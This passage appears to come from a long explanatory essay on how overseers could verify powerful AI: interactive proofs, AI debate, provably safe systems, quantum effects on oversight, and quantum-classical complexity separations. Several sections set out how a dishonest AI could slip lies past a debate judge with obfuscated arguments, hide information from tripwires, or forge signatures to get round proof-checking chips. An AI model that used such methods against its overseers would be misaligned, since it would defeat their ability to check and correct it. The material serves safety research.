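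An AI that could find two texts with the same fingerprint could convince the verifier of false claims. An argument therefore gives a hardness-based guarantee, with f as the task of finding such a pair. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that arguments are already widely used because they are short and quick to check. Anyone assessing a safety scheme that promises "proofs" from an AI should find out whether it means arguments or proofs that hold however much the AI can compute.

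### Models that prove their own answers

A language model that gets 90 percent of algebra questions right may still be wrong about the one a student has just asked. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, a short program written by people. The verifier is sound for every question and every prover, even one that has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. The model's success rate at producing proofs is only an average, so it may fail to prove some answers, and the user then knows not to rely on them.

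They tested this on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, a model supplies the numbers -1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that 84 × (-1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If a model claimed the answer was 3, it would need two integers that make the sum equal 3, and there are none, because the sum is always a multiple of 6. This verifier is never wrong, so it doesn't need random questions.

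The models were tiny, with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues trained one model only to answer, and it was right 99.8 percent of the time. Another model, trained on examples of accepted proofs, answered correctly 98.8 percent of the time but could prove only 60.3 percent of its answers. Further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted raised the share it could prove to 78.3 percent. Showing the model some intermediate steps of the calculation during training worked best, raising that share to 96 percent.

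The safety guarantee was the same for all of these models. The one that proved 60.3 percent of its answers was less useful than the one that proved 96 percent, but neither could get the verifier to accept a false answer. The limitation is that someone has to write a correct verifier for each task. Amit and colleagues also needed a separate model for each task. Writing a verifier is easy for common divisors, but nobody knows how to write one for the claim that a plan is safe.

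### Debate in front of a human judge

Asking people may be the only way to test whether a legal contract is sound. Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that Shamir's theorem fails for computations that consult an oracle. Efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete.

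In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs by having two of them answer a question and take turns criticising each other. A person decides which AI said the most useful true things, and that AI gets the reward. The scheme is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, even on questions that are far too hard for the judge.

One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them, but he can ask Alice for separate counts of the lower and upper halves. If her two counts add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, says which one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and check whether one number is prime at the end.

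Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge, assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Suppose Alice lies about how many primes are in a range, then gives a count for each half. Bob has to know which half contains the lie, but the best known way to count primes among n-bit numbers takes about 2^(n/2) steps. If Alice can lie about ranges that Bob can't count, she wins. The original proposal therefore rests on what they call its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and they describe the complexity results as "analogies only".

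If the debaters are all-powerful, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of simple logical steps, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a computation of about a billion steps, Bob's pointer takes 30 bits. The judge then reads three more bits, which are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. These 33 bits are enough to judge the whole computation if Bob can be relied on to find the mistake.

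### Honest debaters with limited computing power

The 2023 paper removes the need for an all-powerful honest debater. It proves that the honest debater can win using only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. This works because Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps simple enough for a person to check, and Bob goes through them and points to a wrong one. More computing power can help Alice think of cleverer lies, but it doesn't make any single step harder to check.

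However, a superintelligence may know many things for which no such argument exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful AI might do computations that people could not understand from any transcript of reasonable length. They also assume that both debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, which they say may overestimate the AIs' ability.

The judge's workload in these theorems is "constant", meaning that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. In the version for uncertain human judgements, Alice states the probability that a person would agree with each step, and the judge tests one disputed probability by polling people. The published formula requires about 20 million answers, even when small changes in human judgement barely affect the outcome. Nobody would run it that way, and a machine-checked version of the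 proof uses different constants.

Writing out everything also takes a lot of work, so researchers would like debates that examine only the disputed part, as in the prime-counting example. But Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in 2020 that such debates have a serious flaw. In tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

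For example, suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test shows that she is wrong, so both debaters know it. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and, for each range, claims that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which one without finding a factor of x. Nobody knows a feasible way to do that, so he has to guess, and he will almost certainly be wrong.

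Computational hardness helps the operators of an encrypted box, but in a debate it can help the dishonest AI, because the honest debater may have to solve a hard problem to expose a lie. If factoring turned out to be easy, the dishonest AI could no longer use it to hide a lie.

### Estimating instead of searching

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the lie. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob gives a probability that each is true, and Alice picks one where she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low. They continue with that claim, and Alice earns a reward only if she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

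Suppose Alice divides her claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error again in the next round, Bob will be off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing from an error she cannot locate.

The theorem allows Bob only somewhat more computing power than Alice, and how much more depends on how many parts she uses. With q parts per round, Bob's computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q). This is 128 for two parts and about 10 billion for ten, so the number of parts has to stay small. Alice's absolute ability doesn't matter, so the theorem covers even a superintelligent liar if Bob is slightly more capable than she is, but it gives an ordinary Bob no protection against her.

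Honest arguments must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of their parts must not have a large effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority still supports the drug unless at least a quarter of those positive findings are wrong. A mathematical proof is much less stable, since one false step can invalidate it. When an honest debater has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects a true answer. This makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, because its guarantee against dishonest arguments doesn't require stability.

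Three further limits matter more against a strong optimizer. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him requires already knowing the right answers, so developers have to hope that training finds him. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, not for each one, so an AI could satisfy it while lying about a small share of questions, possibly the ones that matter most. Finally, training may be slow. With a stability value of 4, as in the drug example, and ten rounds, developers might need on the order of a million debates to get a useful training signal.

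The first public version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability was faulty. The three researchers who found and fixed the mistake are now co-authors.

### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and that both assumptions may be unrealistic. They prefer a single prover. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed that this can't work for some computations that consult a black box. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million human answers, the verifier has to check them all.

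So Chen and colleagues assume that the result is robust, for example that it would stay the same if any 1 percent of the answers were changed. If the prover falsifies less than 1 percent, the result is unaffected. If it falsifies more, a check of 500 random answers has less than a 1 percent chance of missing all the false ones. (The prover must also show that it asked the right questions, which takes up most of the technical work.) Robustness is a fairly natural requirement when the answers come from people, who make mistakes anyway.

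Two of their four protocols are sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. The other two are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. One of these needs only a fixed number of messages, however long the computation is. It uses the fewest messages of the four, but a superintelligence might break it.

Human verifiers weaken all these guarantees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. A person reviewing an AI's answer may make mistakes. Even honest debaters who follow the rules can reveal information they shouldn't, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Soundness concerns only whether a claim is true, so it doesn't limit what else an AI communicates while proving it.

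### Requiring proof before anything runs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring proofs for everything a powerful AI can interact with. An AI would write software together with a formal proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the software may and may not do. Chips would run only programs that came with such a proof. DNA synthesizers and drones would act only on requests that came with a proof of safety.

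"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" mainly argues that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". Finding a proof may require an enormous search, but a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The checker for Metamath, a formal proof language, is about 300 lines of Python. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. The scheme needs no hardness assumption because, as long as the axioms are consistent and the checker has no bugs, there is no valid proof of a false statement for the AI to find.

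In 2023 the obvious doubt was whether AI could find proofs about realistic software. Tegmark and Omohundro expected rapid progress, noting that a system from Meta had already proved 82.6 percent of Metamath's theorems without human help. AI has become much better at finding proofs since then. They also expected most of the approved software not to consist of neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. Another AI would have to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much more speculative than finding proofs.

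They go further and argue that this is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. The logic is sound, but a safe system might have only proofs that are too long for anyone to write down, just as in Gödel's version of Hilbert's problem. Failing to find a proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

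The more serious objection is that a proof covers only what is in its specification. "Nobody gets access to this computer without valid credentials" is easy to write formally, but it doesn't forbid an AI from talking someone into giving up a password. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to complete it, and they admit that requirements like not driving humanity extinct are complex to formalize.

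The physical world causes a similar problem, because a proof about a chip is a proof about a mathematical model of the chip. Before Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). Tegmark and Omohundro list hardware modelling as an open problem, along with trustworthy sensors and ways to detect every physically possible form of tampering.

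Their system also depends partly on computational hardness, because the secure chips would check cryptographic signatures as well as proofs. An AI that could forge a signature could give a chip false orders without proving anything false. An AI with unlimited computing power might therefore defeat the network of devices around the proof checker, even though it could not defeat the checker itself.

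### Would quantum computers help the overseers?

In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) asked whether AI alignment researchers need to understand quantum computing, and concluded that they mostly don't. They called their analysis exploratory and based it on three rules of thumb: quantum computers are at most exponentially faster than classical ones, nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it runs, and a quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without losing some of its quantum state.

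They argued that alignment research mainly lacks precise formulations of its problems, whereas quantum computing has only helped solve already formulated problems faster. They also thought that the design of an AI's goals shouldn't depend on its hardware. They wrote that a design isn't really safe if it would become unsafe once the AI gained exponentially more computing power.

By that standard, no hardness-based guarantee would count as safe, including Christiano's box. The standard seems too strict for a box with a long key, since no AI could plausibly build exponentially more hardware. But a new algorithm or a new kind of machine could have the same effect as that extra hardware, so the warning still partly applies.

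Sevilla and Moreno listed four possible exceptions. The first is tripwires, which raise an alarm or intervene when an AI tries to tamper with its own reward. A tripwire that inspects the AI's internal state would have trouble with a quantum AI, because reading the state disturbs it. Hidden information would also be less suspicious than in a classical AI that encrypts its thoughts for no reason, because a quantum AI might hide information merely by using a quantum algorithm. They suggested that a tripwire might itself be quantum and set a flag inside the computation for the overseers to check afterwards.

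The second exception is detecting side effects. If a quantum AI acts on the outside world, part of its quantum state collapses, and overseers might hope to notice this. But measuring the state also collapses it, and parts of the state may already have been classical. Nor does running an AI on a quantum computer naturally box it, because the AI can affect the world whenever it is willing to give up part of its quantum state.

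The other two exceptions require the overseer to have a quantum computer and the AI not to. In adversarial blinding, the overseer hides how the reward works by basing it on random patterns that only a quantum computer can generate efficiently. In informed oversight, the overseer uses the quantum computer to check things that would take the AI exponential time. Sevilla and Moreno were unsure whether anyone could reliably keep an AI away from quantum hardware while checking it. Both ideas also need tasks that are easy for quantum computers but infeasible for classical ones, and the evidence that such tasks exist is largely conjectural.

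## Which gaps between quantum and classical computers are proved, and which are conjectured?

In complexity theory, a separation means that one type of computer can solve a problem that another type can't solve within the same limits. Some separations between quantum and classical (ordinary) computers are unconditional, meaning that their proofs rely on no unproved assumptions. But each of those proofs restricts the classical computer in a way that would not apply to an AI in a data centre. For unrestricted computers, separations are only conjectured, though most theorists find the evidence for them convincing.

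### How a quantum computer saves steps

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has an amplitude for each value. Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but the examples here use only real ones, which can be negative. Squaring a real amplitude gives the probability of reading that value. A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Measuring the qubits produces only one string and destroys the amplitudes, so a quantum computer can't try every answer at once and then pick out the right one. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel before the measurement.

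The smallest example goes back to the physicist David Deutsch. A black box computes a function f that takes one bit and returns one bit, and the task is to find out whether f(0) and f(1) are the same. A classical computer has to query the box twice, but a quantum computer needs only one query. It starts with equal amplitudes for 0 and 1, and the query flips the sign of the amplitude for each input on which f returns 1. The computer then combines the two amplitudes so that their scaled sum becomes the amplitude for reading "same" and their scaled difference becomes the amplitude for reading "different".

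| f(0) | f(1) | Signs after the query | Amplitude of "same" | Amplitude of "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +, + | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | +, − | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −, + | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −, − | −1 | 0 |

The wrong answer always has amplitude zero, so the computer never gives it. The measurement shows whether the two values agree, but not what they are.

### Separations that need no assumption

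In 2018 Sergey Bravyi, David Gosset and Robert König described a problem about a pattern hidden in a grid of bits. A shallow quantum circuit can solve it with the same few layers of operations, however large the grid is. They proved that a classical circuit whose gates each read only a limited number of bits needs more layers as the grid grows, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the grid's size.

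If each gate reads two bits, an output after five layers can depend on at most 2^5 = 32 input bits, so on a grid of a million bits the circuit cannot coordinate distant parts of the output. Measurements on entangled qubits can be correlated across the whole grid in ways that no such classical circuit can reproduce. After 20 layers, however, a classical output can depend on 2^20 bits, which is just over a million, and the argument no longer applies. A laptop, which performs billions of operations in sequence, can solve the problem in polynomial time with ordinary linear algebra. The theorem therefore excludes only classical circuits with very few layers.

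Other unconditional results are about the number of queries a computer must make to a black box, as in Deutsch's example. Jacobs and Mehraban list several standard problems of this type, including Daniel Simon's. In this problem, the box computes a function on n-bit strings that gives two different strings the same output exactly when they differ by a secret pattern s, and the task is to find s. A classical computer has to query until it sees the same output twice, which takes about 2^(n/2) queries. For n = 100, that is about 10^15 queries, while a quantum computer needs a little over 100.

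This exponential gap is fully proved, but the proof assumes that the classical computer learns about f only by querying it. In practice, f would be a program or a chip, and an AI could read the code and perhaps find s in it. Someone could try to scramble the code so that s is hard to extract, but relying on the scrambling would require another hardness assumption.

Query counting can also be used to prove limits on quantum computers. In the 1990s Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can search a black box with fewer than about the square root of the classical number of queries. Grover's algorithm uses about that many, so it is essentially optimal for guessing keys. This bound, too, holds only for an attacker who ignores how the cipher works.

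The third kind of result limits memory. Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues (2025) tested one on a Quantinuum quantum computer in *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources*. A device first receives a description of a random 12-qubit state. Later it receives a randomly chosen measurement and must output a 12-bit string that would be a likely result of making that measurement on that state. The quantum device prepares the state, keeps it in 12 qubits, and then measures it. A classical device may store any notes between the two stages, and the question is how many bits it needs.

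The score for each output is 2^12 times its theoretical probability, minus 1. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect quantum device scores about 1. Over 10,000 trials the quantum computer averaged 0.427. Kretschmer and colleagues proved that any classical device with the same average on this task needs at least 78 bits of memory. They lowered this to 62 bits to allow for an error of five standard errors in the measured average. They also described a classical method that uses 330 bits to match the average, or 382 bits to match a score five standard errors higher.

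Kretschmer and colleagues call the result "provable and permanent", because no future classical algorithm can do the task with fewer bits than the theorem requires. They also mention two possible loopholes. The random measurement was generated before the device had prepared the state, so the device's behavior could in principle have depended on it. The trapped ions might also have used more physical states than 12 ideal qubits have, though a larger experiment would make this less plausible.

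None of this restricts an AI in practice. The 382 bits fit into 48 bytes, enough for 48 letters of plain text. Matching a perfect device with 26 qubits would take at least 1.1 million bits, still only about 140 kilobytes. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the classical device may compute.

These proofs are possible because layers, queries and stored bits are easy to count. A proof of a limit on general-purpose computers would have to cover every polynomial-time program, including programs that use many layers, read the function's code and store as much as they have time to write.

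### Separations that need a black box

Researchers who can't prove a statement about all algorithms look for other compelling evidence (Quanta Magazine, 2026). One common form is an oracle separation, a proof that one type of computer can solve a problem that the other cannot when both can query the same oracle, or black box. To turn a query gap into an oracle separation, theorists fill the box with one hard instance for each input size, chosen so that every algorithm of the weaker type fails on at least one instance.

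The strongest results of this kind use a problem called Forrelation. The task is to decide whether two lists, each with 2^n entries that are either +1 or −1, are independent or related. In an independent pair, every entry is a separate coin flip. To produce a related pair, someone fills the first list with random numbers from a bell curve, applies a Fourier transform (which measures how strongly various regular patterns occur in a list) to get the second, and keeps only the signs of both.

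Each list on its own looks exactly like coin flips. The connection between them is spread so thinly that, for n = 100, the correlation between any one entry of the first list and any one entry of the second is less than one part in 10^15, so a classical computer has to read an enormous number of entries to detect it. According to Aaronson's *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*, a quantum computer can detect it with one query, because it can query all the entries in superposition and produce an amplitude that combines all the pairs at once, with massive cancellation among them.

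In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal used Forrelation to construct an oracle relative to which some problems in BQP lie outside the polynomial hierarchy. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP. An NP question asks whether something exists, such as a group of 300 mutual friends. A question one level up asks whether something exists that works in every case, such as a circuit of at most 1,000 gates that agrees with a given larger circuit on every input. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". If P = NP, then P contains every level of the hierarchy. The Raz–Tal oracle therefore suggests that quantum computers might quickly solve some problems that classical computers could not, even if P = NP.

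Eight years later, Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, constructed an oracle that puts BQP outside IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs. Even an all-powerful prover can't convince a classical verifier of the answer to Forrelation if the verifier can make only polynomially many queries. To prove this, they represent the conversation as a tree, averaging over the verifier's random questions at its turns and taking the maximum over the prover's possible replies at its turns. This gives the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. They then show that replacing lists of independent coin flips with related lists hardly changes this chance, so the verifier can't tell the two cases apart.

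Two months later, Oral and Podder (2026) strengthened the result in *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*. In their version, a quantum computer needs three queries and never makes a mistake, but interactive proofs still fail.

Without an oracle, however, BQP lies inside IP, because PSPACE contains BQP and Shamir's theorem covers all of PSPACE. Fortnow makes this comparison in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The two facts are compatible because Shamir's proof rewrites each step of the computation as a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at random points, and nobody can rewrite the hidden steps of an oracle. Such a proof does not relativize, meaning that it stops working when the computers have access to an arbitrary oracle.

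Raz and Tal's oracle and the 2026 oracle use the same problem and the same kind of argument. Shamir's theorem disproves the claim that classical verifiers can never check quantum computations, so the 2026 oracle can't be used to support that claim. Concluding from the Raz–Tal oracle that BQP is outside the polynomial hierarchy also applies a black-box result to actual computers. That conclusion may be true, but the oracle proof doesn't prove it.

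Oracles have misled researchers in this area before. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle that leaves some coNP problems without interactive proofs (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026, *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*). (A coNP problem asks, for example, whether a logical formula has no solution.) They published it in 1988, and within two years other theorists had proved that all coNP problems do have interactive proofs.

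An oracle separation does establish that certain proof methods can't work. Bouland and colleagues apply this to an overseer who wants to check a quantum computer's work using only a classical one. Shamir's protocol makes this possible in principle, but the prover has to do much more than run the quantum computation. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev found a protocol in which an ordinary quantum computer can act as the prover. It is sound only if the prover can't solve Learning With Errors, the noisy-equations problem behind most homomorphic encryption. After several decades, nobody knows an equally practical protocol without a hardness assumption. The 2026 oracle partly explains why, since any such protocol would have to use methods that don't relativize. For now, a classical overseer who wants proofs of this kind from a single quantum AI has to assume that the AI can't break the cryptography.

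### Why nobody has a proof for real computers

Proving BQP larger than BPP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, since both classes lie between P and PSPACE. PSPACE contains BQP because a classical computer can simulate an n-qubit quantum computer without storing all 2^n amplitudes at once. The amplitude of a final result is a sum over all the routes by which the computation can reach it, so the classical computer can work out one route's contribution, add it to a running total, and reuse the same memory for the next route. This would take impractically long, since 1,000 two-way branches give 2^1000 routes, but PSPACE limits only memory.

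P ≠ PSPACE should be easier to prove than P ≠ NP, because PSPACE contains NP, but nobody has proved either. A proof of P ≠ PSPACE wouldn't be enough to show that quantum computers are stronger than classical ones, because P and PSPACE could differ even if BPP and BQP are equal.

Some problems provably need exponential time, such as deciding who wins from a given position in chess generalized to boards of any size. The proofs ultimately rely on diagonalization, a method that goes through all the fast programs and constructs a problem that each of them gets wrong at least once. But a cryptographic lock can't use these problems, because anyone can quickly test whether a proposed key fits. That puts finding the key in NP, and nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs more than polynomial time.

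One obstacle is relativization. Ordinary diagonalization treats programs as black boxes, so a proof that uses nothing else still works when the programs all have access to the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that these proofs can't settle P versus NP, because some oracles make the two classes equal and others make them different. Such proofs also can't separate BPP from BQP, because P, BPP, BQP and PSPACE all become equal when programs have an oracle that solves PSPACE problems. Any proof that BPP and BQP differ must therefore use some fact about computation that stops being true when that oracle is added.

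A second obstacle comes from cryptography. Many lower-bound proofs identify a property that most functions have but no easily computable function has, and a computer can quickly test for the property in a complete table of a function's values. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called these natural proofs and showed that, if sufficiently strong ciphers exist, natural proofs can't establish that those ciphers are hard to break. A strong cipher produces functions that are easy to compute but look random to every feasible test. Testing for the property in a natural proof would distinguish these functions from random ones, which would break the cipher.

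AI has recently proved lower bounds that long seemed out of reach. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows at least as fast as about n^2.25, which matches an algorithm it had published in October. Aaronson had not expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalization step, which Aaronson thinks should let them avoid the natural-proofs obstacle.

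These results cover only arithmetic circuits, which might be much weaker than computers that handle individual bits. VP ≠ VNP is about the permanent, a sum of products of the entries of a matrix. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) arithmetic operations for an n × n matrix, where Ω means that a constant factor in the exponent is unspecified. The bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but very slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the bound doesn't reach n^3 until n is about 134 million.

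In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow compares using language models on P versus NP to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months or days. He added that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, must once have looked hopeless for the same reason, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. Computational Complexity reported in October that OpenAI had used AI to solve 372 major open problems, under 10 percent of those it had tried, but that none of the results brought a solution to P versus NP any closer. Patrick's argument is a good reason not to call a proof impossible, but operators who want a guarantee now can't use an unproved theorem.

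### Shor's algorithm

The most famous evidence that quantum computers are stronger is an algorithm for factoring that Peter Shor found in 1994. It uses the fact that powers repeat in clock arithmetic. On a clock with 15 hours, the powers of 7 are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four numbers again. The value halfway through the cycle is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, finding the factors from the cycle's length takes a little more arithmetic, but classical computers can do that part quickly.

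The hard part is finding the length of the cycle. For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is usually far too long for a classical computer to list. A quantum computer can hold all the powers in superposition and cancel the amplitudes that don't fit the cycle. The whole computation takes roughly n^3 steps for an n-bit number, or about nine billion for a 2,048-bit number.

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) bases the evidence for this speedup on a comparison between a rigorous quantum algorithm and the classical state of the art, so only the quantum algorithm's speed is proved. The best known classical method, the general number field sieve, takes more than polynomial time. According to *Can PCE solve the factorisation problem via optimisation?* (2026), the largest number publicly factored from the RSA factoring challenge has 829 bits, and factoring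 it took thousands of years of computing time spread over many processors. By the usual estimate of the sieve's running time, a 2,048-bit number would take more than 200 billion times as much work.

Nobody has proved that a faster classical method for factoring doesn't exist. As far as anyone knows, a polynomial-time method wouldn't contradict any other major conjecture in complexity theory, so the main evidence against one is that people have searched and failed to find it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Access to the findings is restricted, so outsiders can't be sure that the published research on factoring is up to date.

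If there were a fast classical factoring algorithm, factoring would no longer be evidence of a gap between BPP and BQP, but this would not prove that the two classes are equal. Quantum computers would still have other apparent advantages, such as simulating molecules and materials, where the number of amplitudes grows exponentially with the number of particles.

### Why easy sampling would be surprising

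Another argument for a gap relies on a belief more widely shared than the belief that factoring is hard. It concerns sampling, where the computer must produce random strings with the same probabilities as a given quantum circuit. Michael Bremner, Richard Jozsa and Dan Shepherd made the argument for one restricted type of quantum circuit, and Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov made it for devices that send single photons through a network of mirrors. Jacobs and Mehraban include both among the models that are probably weaker than a full quantum computer, which makes them attractive for experiments.

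The argument starts by assuming that a fast classical program can sample exactly from the circuit's output. The program's only source of randomness is coin flips, so the probability of an output is the fraction of coin-flip sequences that lead to it. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a machine at a low level of the polynomial hierarchy can estimate any such fraction to within a small percentage.

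For a quantum circuit, the same probability is much harder to estimate because it is the square of a sum of positive and negative contributions. Suppose the positive contributions add up to 1,000,000 and the negative ones to 999,990. Someone who knows each total only to within one percent knows almost nothing about the difference of 10. For suitable circuits, estimating these probabilities is as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. In the photon version, the contributions add up to a permanent, the same quantity as in VP ≠ VNP.

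As Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity, Seinosuke Toda proved that anyone who can do such counting can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. If a fast classical sampler existed, the counting could be done within the third level of the hierarchy, so the hierarchy would collapse to that level, which would contain all the levels above it. Most theorists consider this very unlikely, for much the same reasons they believe P ≠ NP.

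A quantum computer doesn't cause the same collapse, because Stockmeyer's method relies on fixing a classical sampler's coin flips in advance and examining how the output depends on them. Nobody can do this with the randomness of a quantum measurement. A quantum computer can draw samples without being able to calculate how likely they were.

The lower bound for VP ≠ VNP shows that no circuit with polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent exactly. This doesn't prove the sampling argument's conclusion, because a classical sampler could work without computing a permanent.

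The argument in this form requires the classical program to match the ideal probabilities almost perfectly, which no actual quantum device does. A fair comparison requires the program only to do about as well as a noisy device, but the argument then needs extra conjectures. A program that is allowed a small total error could concentrate it on the few probabilities that are hard to estimate. Theorists must therefore assume that estimating a typical probability of a random circuit is also hard, even with a small error allowed. They also need the probabilities to be spread fairly evenly over the possible outputs, since otherwise the allowed error would be larger than most of the probabilities. They have proved this second condition for several families of circuits, but in the original photon proposal it was another conjecture.

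Even these conjectures cover only devices with a small total error. If a circuit has 1,000 operations and each fails 0.5% of the time, fewer than 1% of runs are free of errors. To argue that such a device is hard to imitate, researchers directly assume that no fast classical program can score even slightly better than guessing on their chosen test. That assumption is much closer to the conclusion, and the argument that the hierarchy would otherwise collapse no longer supports it. Kretschmer and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the classical hardness of the sampling experiments still depended on unproved assumptions, which is why they chose to measure memory.

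### Problems without structure

Shor's algorithm works because powers repeat in a regular cycle, and Forrelation has a hidden connection between two lists. Random data almost never contain such structure, and Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that quantum computers can't have a very large advantage on yes-or-no questions about such data. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. PSI had found the proof with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model.

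The theorem is about polynomials. In 1998 Robert Beals and colleagues showed that if a quantum algorithm makes T queries to a string of bits, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in those bits of degree at most 2T. The theorem also uses influence, which measures how much a function's value typically changes when one bit flips. In a majority vote among 101 people who vote at random, for example, each person's influence is about 8 percent, the chance that the other 100 votes split evenly.

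Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the theorem applies to any polynomial of degree d whose values always lie between 0 and 1 and vary substantially from input to input. At least one bit must then have an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d, and PSI's proof gives roughly 1/d^6. A classical computer can therefore imitate the quantum algorithm by reading an influential bit, substituting its value into the polynomial, and repeating until no influential bits remain. The polynomial is then nearly constant, so the computer can estimate how likely the quantum algorithm is to answer "yes".

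For most inputs, this takes a number of queries that is polynomial in T, so the theorem rules out an exponential quantum advantage in queries for these problems. It doesn't show that the classical method is practical, because the polynomial may be large. With T = 10, the degree can be 20, and 20^6 is 64 million. The theorem also limits only the number of queries, so the simulation may take a long time to decide which bits to read.

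*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that a quantum computer needs structure to read exponentially less of the input than a classical computer. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, went much further and wrote that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson objected that the theorem rules out only an advantage that he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, because the function in the algorithm's central step is periodic and therefore far from random. It also doesn't affect the simulation of physics and chemistry, which generally doesn't involve a black box.

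The restriction to yes-or-no questions matters too. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum advantage for a search problem, which asks for a solution instead of a yes or no. The advantage holds even when the black box is completely random, and anyone could quickly check a proposed solution.

The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem gives only limited reassurance that a cipher with no visible structure would leave a quantum AI with little advantage. Breaking a cipher usually means finding something, and the theorem doesn't cover search problems. The square-root bound from the 1990s does limit the advantage for simple key guessing. But an actual cipher is a short program with a definite design, even if its outputs look random. If that design contains structure that nobody has noticed, neither result applies.

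### A gap that depends on access

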